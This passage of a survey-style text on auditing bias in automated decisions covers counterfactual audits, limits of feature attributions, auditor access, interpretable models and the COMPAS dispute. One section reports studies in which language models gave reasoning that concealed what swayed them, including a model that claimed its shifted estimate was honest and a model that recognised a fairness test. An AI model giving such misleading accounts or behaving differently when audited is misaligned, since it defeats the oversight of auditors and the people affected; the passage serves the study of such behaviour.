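Group statistics do not identify the individuals whom a biased system harmed. New York City's bias audit law, for example, asks for selection rates by group, which leave a recruiter with no idea which rejections to reconsider. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a matched test for every candidate. The auditor resets the protected attributes, and any close proxies on a chosen list, to the values of the favoured group, then scores the candidate again:

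shift = original score − score after the reset

A negative shift means the protected attributes lowered the score. The program flags a decision if the reset would reverse it, and lists how much each protected attribute contributed.

Barach tested the program on 1994 census data, with an income above $50,000 standing in for "advance to interview", and on COMPAS data about criminal defendants, not on hiring records as the title suggests. Barach also trained the audited models, which took the protected attributes as inputs. In the census test, women advanced at 7.8% of the men's rate. The program flagged 8.0% of the 14,653 decisions. Only 0.9% of all decisions, affecting about 130 people, were rejections that the reset would have turned into approvals. In most of the other flagged cases, the reset would have turned an approval into a rejection.

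The size of the shift identifies reversed decisions with a score of 0.963, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Group membership alone scores 0.672. Reviewers who check the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts find 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% if they choose decisions by group.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because Barach defines a harmed candidate by the same two scores that produce the shift. Anyone who has both scores can list all 130 or so harmed candidates exactly, without ranking anyone. The comparison shows that the size of a shift is a decent guide to whether it crosses the cut-off, but not that the method agrees with any independent evidence of discrimination.

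An earlier version of the method scored each decision by the share of its total attribution that fell on protected inputs. It did worse than chance, at 0.265, because it ignored how close the candidate was to the cut-off. A large contribution from a protected input may make no difference to someone far below the cut-off, while a small one can keep a borderline candidate from getting an interview.

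The itemised explanations are also less reliable than the test. One rejected candidate scored 28.1, about 38 points below the 66.3 she would have scored after the reset. The explanation assigns −9.83 points to being female, −7.16 to being over forty and −4.52 to belonging to a racial minority. These add up to −21.5, little more than half the difference, because they come from a simplified linear model fitted to the scores.

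Reversing every flagged decision raised the women's rate from 7.8% to 44.9% of the men's, still far below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which the method treats as merit although they correlate with the protected attributes. The method can therefore identify people harmed by direct bias or by proxies that the auditor listed. The auditor has to go back to group comparisons to detect bias through other proxies.

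### Why one explanation proves little

Explanation methods can disagree about the same case even when each is working properly. For the refused loan applicant, LIME gives income a positive weight, SHAP gives it zero, and the nearest counterfactual may change only income. Anyone can see how these results fit together when the model is a two-line rule, but not when it is complex. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which different methods, or different settings of one method, gave widely different results.

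Correlated inputs cause a further problem because a model can distribute weight among them in many ways without changing its scores. Suppose half the lender's applicants are women, every woman has a career gap of 1.8 years and every man has one of 0.2 years. Each actual applicant then gets the same score under all three rules below. The SHAP values are for a woman and use the common simplification of treating inputs as unrelated.

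| Points the rule subtracts | SHAP for career gap | SHAP for sex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per year of gap | −2.4 | 0 |
| 1.5 per year of gap, 2.4 for women, 0.3 for everyone | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 4.8 for women, 0.6 for everyone | 0 | −2.4 |

The rules fit the lender's past data equally well, so chance events in training may determine which one the lender ends up with. An auditor who relied on SHAP would clear the lender of direct bias under the first rule and accuse it under the third, although women fare exactly the same under both. Whether the model uses sex directly may matter in court, but the auditor can settle that more simply by changing the sex field and rerunning the model.

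*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies only on the fact that equally good models can rank two inputs in opposite orders. In the example, a faithful ranking puts the career gap first under one rule and sex first under another, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one of the rules, and a ranking that leaves the two inputs unordered is incomplete.

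Routine data preparation can change an explanation too. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a model fixed and changed only how the data recorded age. For one person in a census dataset from Virginia, age was the most important input when recorded in years. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 equal-width bands, age fell to fifth. In some cases it moved by up to 20 places. An auditor who reads "age ranks fifth" therefore needs to know how the analyst prepared the data.

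All of this can happen even when everyone is honest, but a company can also supply explanations that hide discrimination, as studies in Popoola and Sheppard's survey show.

### What mathematicians have proved

Better software will not remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the inputs' contributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on that input's effect.

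A model with a single input illustrates the source of the difficulty. If income is the only input, completeness requires its contribution to equal the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average. An applicant who scores 53 where the average is 59 gets −6 for income, regardless of whether a small pay rise would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with many inputs, under two assumptions. The input must be able to take a range of values around the person's own, and the comparison data must include values outside that range. The type of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the person with straight-line segments elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks are. For any two ways that the model might respond to the input, there are then models that respond in each way and have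 identical attributions. Any test that uses only the attribution must satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the test's lowest success rate on any model that responds to the input, and specificity is its lowest success rate on any model that does not. A test that is right at least 80% of the time about every responsive model is therefore right at most 20% of the time about some unresponsive model, so it does no better than guessing.

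The theorem applies to inputs such as income or career gap in a neural network, and proxies are often inputs of this kind. It does not apply to a simple weighted sum like the lender's rule, which SHAP describes correctly, or to a sex field with two values, where the auditor can just try the other value.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval, and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in the input. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only a small neighbourhood around the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. There was no way to tell in advance when they would work.

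An auditor can test how sensitive a model is to small input changes by querying it repeatedly. In one example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would catch over 90% of models whose output moves by more than 1% when the inputs change by 5%, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. That is a lot of queries for an applicant, but not for an auditor who can query the model by computer.

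Günther and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, which many explanations still don't meet. They compare the set of all models consistent with a person's prediction to the subset also consistent with the explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset allows fewer patterns of predictions for some random sample of other people. Otherwise, the recipient learns nothing certain about the model's predictions for anyone else.

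What an auditor can establish from explanations depends on what they already know about the model. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree (a branching series of questions about the inputs) of any depth. It becomes informative if the auditor knows that the tree's depth is limited to a fixed number of questions. Counterfactuals are uninformative for complex models unless the program that generates them is guaranteed to find the closest case with a different outcome, and practical programs are not. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help.

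That last result concerns certainty, so it does not rule out averaging SHAP values by group to reach a probable conclusion, which is usually all an auditor needs. Günther and colleagues leave that case for future work. An auditor with access to the model can also look up how deep its trees are. The result therefore most limits people who receive only explanations, as applicants usually do.

### Explanations as leads

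Günther and colleagues say that explanations are still helpful for exploring data and finding programming errors, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. An auditor can similarly use them to form hypotheses to test on outcomes.

At the lender, average SHAP values by sex suggest that the career gap explains the difference between men's and women's scores. The auditor can test this by setting everyone's gap to the overall average of one year and rerunning the model. Women's average score rises from 56.6 to 59 and men's falls from 61.4 to 59, so the gap accounts for the whole difference. The auditor can then compare approved borrowers who have similar incomes but different career gaps. If those with long gaps repay just as often, the penalty has no obvious business justification, but if they repay less often, the lender has an argument for keeping it.

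If SHAP had pointed to the wrong input, the rerun would have shown this within minutes. An explanation that shows no sign of bias is more dangerous, because an auditor who accepts it may stop looking. Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair.

### What an auditor needs to see

These tests require access that companies often refuse to give. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access.

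| Access | What it lets an auditor do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run test cases; change inputs and compare the results | Failures that nobody thought to test; the causes of a disparity |
| The model itself | Search for failures more efficiently; study what the model represents internally | Faults in the training data or target; how staff use the scores |
| Data and documents | Check the target, the training records and the developers' own tests | How the model treats a new case, unless the auditor can also query it |

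*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system. Queries work on any type of model, and the answers show how the system behaves. They also carry less risk for the company than fuller access. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that queries are useful, but they argue that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, and that the results depend on which cases the auditor thinks to try.

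Access to a model's internals can sometimes give an auditor stronger evidence that a bias is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. If an auditor cannot recover a user's politics from the model's internal activity, that is better evidence against this kind of flattery than any set of sample conversations. An auditor could look for traces of sex or race in the same way.

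For scoring systems, though, data and documents may be more useful. At the three hypothetical banks with identical approval figures, an auditor would find the postcode penalty and the heavy weight on debt by querying the models, but would need the training records to discover the shortage of past borrowers from group B. Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause of the bias from inputs, scores, health records and the training target, without needing to examine the model's internal workings. They note that researchers who lack such information can document a disparity but must guess at the mechanism.

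Companies object that wider access would leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run tests on the company's own servers without copying the model, or develop tests on a mock version and have the company run them on the real model. Auditors can also work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do, or under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditor had. A finding of no bias is much weaker evidence from an auditor who could only submit test cases than from one who also had the training data.

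## Do the reasons a language model gives reveal its bias?

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can return a decision along with reasons in plain words. A credit-scoring formula returns only a number, so finding out what drove it takes a separate method. Employers already use language models to screen CVs, and researchers are testing them on loan applications. If the written reasons were accurate, a recruiter or a rejected applicant could spot a forbidden reason by reading them.

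Researchers call a model's stated reasons faithful when they match what actually drove its answer. The chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, may not be faithful, because it is more text from the same model and can offer a plausible justification that leaves out something that changed the decision. In an early demonstration, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models followed hints in a prompt without acknowledging them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a paper on screening anonymised CVs, cites their work as a warning that written reasons can rationalise a biased decision.

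*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model. A fictional janitor with an income of $156,564 applied for a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application listed him as Caucasian, the model refused the loan, calling his income suspiciously high for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. When the application listed him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. The published extracts from the model's reasoning give only financial grounds. Each answer looks sensible alone, so a reader has to compare the two to notice the problem.

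### A test for unmentioned bias

Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that makes many such comparisons. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing the tested model's decisions, and proposes concepts that might sway a biased reader, such as gender, the ethnicity a name suggests, or the formality of the writing.

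For each concept, a language model then writes two versions of every application that differ, as far as possible, only in that concept. For instance, "Neil" might become "Neila". Another model checks the pairs for unintended differences, and this check removed 42% of the candidate concepts. The model under test decides on each version and writes out its reasoning.

The statistical test, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If the concept made no difference, random variation should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. The invented counts below are for 1,000 CVs, each with a female and a male version.

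| | Male version accepted | Male version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Female version accepted** | 400 | 70 |
| **Female version rejected** | 30 | 500 |

The model accepts 470 female versions and 430 male ones, so the effect is 4 percentage points in favour of women. The test statistic is

(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 10,000 trials. The program tests many concepts, and some would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck, so the threshold must be stricter. With 90 concepts, it is 0.05/90, or about 0.0006, and this concept meets it.

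The last step filters out biases that the model states. Another language model reads the reasoning in the 100 pairs where the decision changed. If the reasoning cites gender as a factor in more than 30% of them, the program drops gender. If it does so in only 12, the program reports gender as an unmentioned bias. To save money, the program also drops a concept before testing if the model cites it in over 30% of its answers to the original applications.

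This filter can miss biases because it counts a statement that a factor is irrelevant as a mention. If a model wrote that it was ignoring an applicant's ethnicity but was swayed by it anyway, that bias could be left off the list. An empty list therefore doesn't show that a model is fair. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had no unmentioned biases in university admissions, largely because it mentioned demographic factors so often that the filter removed 87% of the concepts.

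The 30% threshold can also lead the program to list a bias as unmentioned when the model mentions it in many of the decisions it affects. In the invented example, 30 changes favoured men, so about 30 of the 70 that favoured women were probably random too, which leaves about 40 that gender caused. If the model named gender in half of those 40, its mention rate across all 100 changes would be only 20%.

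That cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4 so rarely mentioned ethnicity, though. The published effect and p-value for its loan decisions imply that the decision changed in about 150 of 1,490 pairs, roughly 120 of them in favour of the minority applicant. The model mentioned ethnicity in 1.7% of the changed pairs, which is two or three.

### What seven models left out

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the unmentioned biases they found, with effects in percentage points.

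| Task | Gender | Race, ethnicity or religion | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (1,336 CVs) | Five models favour women, by 2.8 to 5.1 | Five favour Black candidates, by 2.7 to 5.1 | One favours Spanish speakers, by 4.0 |
| Loans (2,500 applications) | Five favour women, by 1.5 to 2.8 | Two favour minorities, by 2.0 to 6.0 | Three favour good English, by 2.1 to 4.8; two favour a formal tone, by 3.3 to 4.4 |
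| University admission (1,500 applications) | Three favour women, by 2.6 to 6.0 | Four favour minorities, by 2.6 to 5.8 | None |

About a third of the published 95% confidence intervals include zero, which is odd for effects that passed such a strict test. The intervals seem to treat the two versions of each application as unrelated samples. Treating the invented counts the same way gives an interval from −0.4 to 8.4 points, even though the paired test gives strong evidence of an effect.

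The researchers also tested whether the program could find biases they had planted. They instructed the larger Gemma model to favour certain applicants, secretly in some runs and openly in others. The program caught 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because it mistook related words in ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the bias.

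Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic effect on decisions a bias, so some of the biases they found may be defensible. A bank might argue that it can learn something about borrowers from careful writing, but careful writing could also be a proxy for national origin. The preference for Spanish looks like a proxy too. In a small follow-up with four other models, adding fluent Spanish to a CV raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference, but none of these effects passed the full test.

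Whether a model's answers mention an influence can depend on the task. In a follow-up hiring test, good English had a far larger effect, 21.5 points, but 79% of the model's answers mentioned it. Training a model to reason at length did not obviously reduce the number of unmentioned biases. On the loan task, QwQ-32B, which had such training, had as many as a related model without it.

All the gender and race effects favour women and minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect overcorrection in post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a model to human preferences, and suggest comparing models before and after it. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made that comparison with ten pairs of models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They found that post-training increased the advantages of female and Black candidates about fivefold. Across all the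 post-trained models, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely to be selected than white ones. Disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be selected, and post-training had made their position worse. An auditor could miss the gender and race effects by looking only for old patterns of discrimination, or the disability effect by assuming that post-training helps every disadvantaged group.

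### How often the reasoning gives a bias away

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked five small open models questions that invite stereotypes. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which one committed a crime. In half the versions, the answer isn't in the text, so the correct response is that there is not enough information. A larger model judged whether the small models' reasoning was biased, and the researchers compared those judgments with the small models' answers for 11 types of bias.

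The correlation was below 0.6 in every case. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56, so bias in the reasoning accounted for 9% to 31% of the variation in the answers. The true link may be stronger, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, including "not enough information" when the text did identify the culprit. Errors by the judging model would also weaken the correlation.

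When Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, the models' answers generally became fairer, and biased reasoning made them worse. So a chain of thought can affect the answer that follows it, even if it omits other influences.

In one clinical experiment, how often a model's reasoning revealed its bias depended heavily on the type of bias. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained copies of a small model to make biased choices in medical exam questions. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. The training rewarded only the choice of answer, not any particular reasoning. They then asked the models for step-by-step reasoning and measured how often the reasoning behind a biased answer openly used the planted bias.

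They also had another language model audit each copy by questioning it to find out what was wrong. The auditor did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. The more often a copy's reasoning revealed its bias, the better the auditor did (a correlation of 0.79). This suggests that written reasons help an auditor mainly with biases that a model tends to mention. These biases were planted in a 2024 model, and biases learned in ordinary training may surface less often.

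### Realistic prompts and internal activity

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found bias that the models' reasoning did not reveal. They gave models real CVs with the names changed to suggest race and gender, along with instructions not to discriminate. The instructions worked in a bare prompt, but adding an employer's name, location and description of its culture produced gaps of 6 to 9 points between Black and white candidates in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the models to reason first removed these gaps, but the gaps returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points, and they consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

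The researchers searched the reasoning for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o read it, but found no mention of either. They then examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet, with its trained reasoning mode switched on, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. None of that reasoning acknowledged the influence of race or gender either. With 63 cases, the true rate of mention could be as high as about 5%.

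Karvonen and Marks then turned to the models' internal activity, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activity for texts about one group and for texts about another. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents race or gender. For every new text, they moved the activity v to the midpoint b between the groups:

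v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Suppose men's CVs average 2 along the gender direction and women's average 6. The midpoint is 4, so CVs at 1 and 7 both move to 4. The rest of the activity stays the same.

In four open models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It also lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The same technique can help trace a proxy. Even without names, the models favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college over those from two mostly white universities. Editing the race direction, which the researchers had derived from quite different texts, greatly reduced this preference. This is good evidence that the models treated the college mainly as a proxy for race, rather than responding to its prestige or location. Reading the models' reasoning would not have provided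 this evidence.

The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have. It can also backfire. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that removing the gender direction from models that recommend books and films made the recommendations for women and men differ more. Anyone who edits a model this way therefore has to measure its decisions again.

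Other researchers look for individual features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular ideas. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that responded both to "African American" and to words such as "incarceration". Their results were mixed overall, but they considered such features more useful than chains of thought for identifying reliance on race. In the clinical experiment, three tools of this general kind helped the auditor find the race bias, but one of them made the auditor worse at finding the age bias.

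Internal differences between groups do not always affect decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models' internal scores for a candidate's expertise differed by race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports a similar pattern for mortgages. Its main model approved applicants with Black and white names equally often, although the model's internal activity distinguished the two groups more strongly in later layers. When the researchers added the difference between the groups back into the activity at certain layers, nearly all the affected decisions reversed.

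The paper concludes that testing outputs is not enough. However, the reversals came from adding the difference at 5 to 40 times its average size, so they show what the model could be made to do, not how it treats ordinary applicants. The result matters most for a lender that plans to retrain the model or reword its instructions, since either change could cause the hidden difference to affect decisions. The lender would have to repeat its paired tests after every such change.

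### Models from 2026

Arcuschin and colleagues found biases in models from 2025. Two audits of newer models found less bias in decisions, but neither examined the reasons the models gave.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, loans and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured, or larger. The researchers also showed a model four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for. It described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the comparison was disguised.

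Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to CVs. But running the same CVs again changed 30% of the places on GPT-6 Luna's shortlists and 18% on GPT-6.1 Sol's. With this much random variation, a small bias is hard to detect, and a single changed decision is poor evidence of bias. An auditor first has to run the unchanged CVs several times to learn how much the results vary on their own.

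*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) used the models' stated reasons to decide which changes in decision were real effects. If a model reached different decisions on the two versions but gave equivalent reasons, the researchers classed the change as random. Otherwise, they classed it as a real effect. This method relies too heavily on the stated reasons, because a model that changes its decision at random may well write a different justification to match.

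The best evidence on whether newer models disclose what influences them comes from outside hiring and lending. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for factual estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good or bad cause depending on the answer. In one case, an estimate under 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and gradually revised its estimate down to 36 million, but repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the estimate was honest. In a similar case, Qwen3.6, a Chinese open model, wrote that it should aim for a number on the side of the threshold that would benefit the good cause.

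The Claude example is more misleading than reasoning that never mentions the donation, because a reader who trusted it would conclude that the donation had played no part. The filter in *Biases in the Blind Spot* would also count this kind of text as a mention. For most commercial models, outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning, and Betley and colleagues found that final answers often disclosed even less.

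### What silence is worth

It is still reasonable to read the reasons a model gives, because they are easy to collect, they sometimes state a bias outright, and the clinical experiment suggests that they help an auditor find it. But an auditor still needs to check what they state about applicants' backgrounds. Grok's reasoning described these backgrounds as irrelevant to loans but as an advantage in admissions, and only a paired test can show whether either statement matches the decisions.

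If a model's explanations don't mention a bias, how much an auditor can infer from that depends on how often a real bias would appear in them. Suppose it appears in 10% of the affected answers. One answer without a mention would be almost no evidence of fairness, but the chance of finding no mention in 50 affected answers would be below 1%, provided that the answers are independent. At 1.7%, the rate in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, that chance would be 42%. If the explanations never mention the bias, reading more of them won't help. The auditor can't know the mention rate in advance, so a lack of mentions can't serve as evidence of fairness unless someone has measured the rate for that model, task and type of bias. Measuring it requires paired tests, which would reveal the bias directly.

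An auditor can still use the model's reasons to decide what to test. The program that Arcuschin and colleagues built generates a list of concepts to test without using the tested model's answers, and it can't find a bias involving a concept that isn't on the list. If candidates' hobbies or home towns keep coming up in a model's reasoning, the auditor can add them.

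## When should a high-stakes decision use an interpretable model?

An organisation can avoid much of the trouble with explanations by choosing an interpretable model, whose full decision rule a person can read. For example, anyone with a copy of the lender's rule can see that it subtracts 3 points for each year of career gap, so nobody needs a second method to infer the penalty.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for interpretable models. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead.

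### Rudin's argument

The argument for using an interpretable model assumes that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the black box in every case, the organisation could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

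An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A simpler model built to imitate it might use race instead. The imitation could match the original's predictions fairly well, but it would give a false explanation if it attributed a defendant's predicted re-arrest to his being Black.

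This premise works best against imitations of that kind. Other explanations can be exactly true. The counterfactual "You would have got the loan with an income of £42,500" is a fact about the lender's model, but it leaves out nearly everything else about the model, as feature attributions do. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason. The most useful one describes the change easiest for the applicant, and a lender doesn't know whether a particular person would find it easier to cut her debts by $5,000 or to find a job that pays $500 more a week.

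Rudin's second premise is that interpretable models often predict as well as black boxes when the data are structured and the inputs have a clear meaning, such as age, income and number of missed payments. In a 2018 competition, the American credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes.

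A readable model can also help its developers improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, switching algorithms on a fixed dataset changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the records and refitting the model.

Several of these examples come from Rudin's own projects, and they can't show that a good readable model always exists. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) also want to replace black boxes, but they write in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* that people still often have to choose between readability and performance. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average,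 even if it is opaque. An organisation can settle the question for its own data by fitting both kinds of model and comparing them on cases used to fit neither.

Rudin concludes from the two premises that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and proposes two possible laws. The stricter law would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder law would make anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so even this law would force developers to try those methods. Rudin expects commercial resistance, because a company can charge for each prediction from a secret formula but would struggle to charge for a rule that fits on an index card.

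### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that fits. Rudin gives this example, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

| Step | If the person is... | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aged 18–20 and male | Arrest |
| 2 | otherwise, aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
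| 3 | otherwise, someone with more than three prior offences | Arrest |
| 4 | anyone else | No arrest |

A program called CORELS found this list in records from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. According to Rudin, the finished list of rules is as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs.

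The direct bias in the list's first line is easy to see. The list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record, and the prediction for him changes when he turns 21. A reader can also confirm that race is not an input, but can't see how many Black and white defendants each line applies to, or whether uneven policing has distorted the records.

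A points score adds up a few whole numbers. Rudin's example predicts arrest within three years of release from prison:

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 more |
| Prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18–24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total converts to a risk by the formula

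risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests for theft scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. At 45, the same record would score 0, or 26.9%. A computer chose the inputs and the points, but a judge can check the sum in their head. The judge can also see that the score leaves out how serious the latest crime was, and take that into account.

A reader looking for proxies might pick out the third line. Local ordinances often cover minor matters such as drinking in public, yet one such arrest raises the score as much as going from two prior arrests to five. If the police enforce these ordinances mainly in certain neighbourhoods, the point added for such an arrest could be a proxy for race.

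Points scores can expose direct bias too. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) includes a points score fitted to credit card records from Taiwan. It predicts that a customer will default if they have more than 10 points. Each late payment in the two most recent months adds 5 points, and being female adds 2. If a man and a woman both paid late in both months and have no other points, he gets 10 and she gets 12, so the model predicts that only she will default.

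Additive models replace the points with curves:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(prior arrests) + f₃(income) + ...

Each curve can bend, so an extra year of age may matter a lot at 20 and hardly at all at 60. A reader can inspect the curves one at a time because the effect of one input does not depend on the others.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Because some of the models were readable, the researchers could see that one had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that trusted the model could have sent asthmatic patients home without the intensive care they needed.

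The researchers also had a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided it was too risky to use. It had probably learned the same thing about asthma, and nobody could tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later fitted an additive model to pneumonia data. Its asthma term also lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor could find that term and remove it. An accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the test records contained the same pattern. To recognize the error, the doctor had to know that asthma is dangerous. If the misleading term had involved a less familiar factor, a doctor might have missed it or taken it for a discovery.

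*No silver bullet* points out that the term "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and Rudin agrees that its meaning depends on the field. Whether a model is readable can also depend on who is reading it. A lender's model might contain hundreds of grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades". It is readable for a refused applicant, who needs to see only one ground that applies to her, but an auditor looking for proxies would have to read them all.

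People who use a short, clear model may still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw a clear model, which showed its inputs and weights, and others saw only the inputs. People were best at predicting the output of a clear model with two inputs. But those who saw a clear model were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual flat, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overloaded them.

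That experiment was about large errors in single cases, not bias against groups. Still, it suggests that an organisation should have someone read the model carefully before using it, rather than rely on busy staff to read it again for every case.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is an example of a high-stakes model that nobody outside the company that makes it, Northpointe, can read. American courts use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Northpointe calculates the scores from 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) compared the scores of people in Broward County with what those people did over the next two years, and accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants.

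| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not re-offend, but COMPAS had rated them higher-risk | 45% | 23% |
| Re-offended, but COMPAS had rated them low-risk | 28% | 48% |
| Re-offended, among those with a higher-risk rating | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the first two rows. COMPAS was almost twice as likely to give a higher-risk rating to a Black defendant who did not reoffend as to a white defendant who did not. Northpointe replied by appealing to calibration, the requirement that a rating mean the same thing whoever receives it. The third row supports Northpointe, since a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

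Both sides had their arithmetic roughly right. The three rows are linked by an identity:

first row = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

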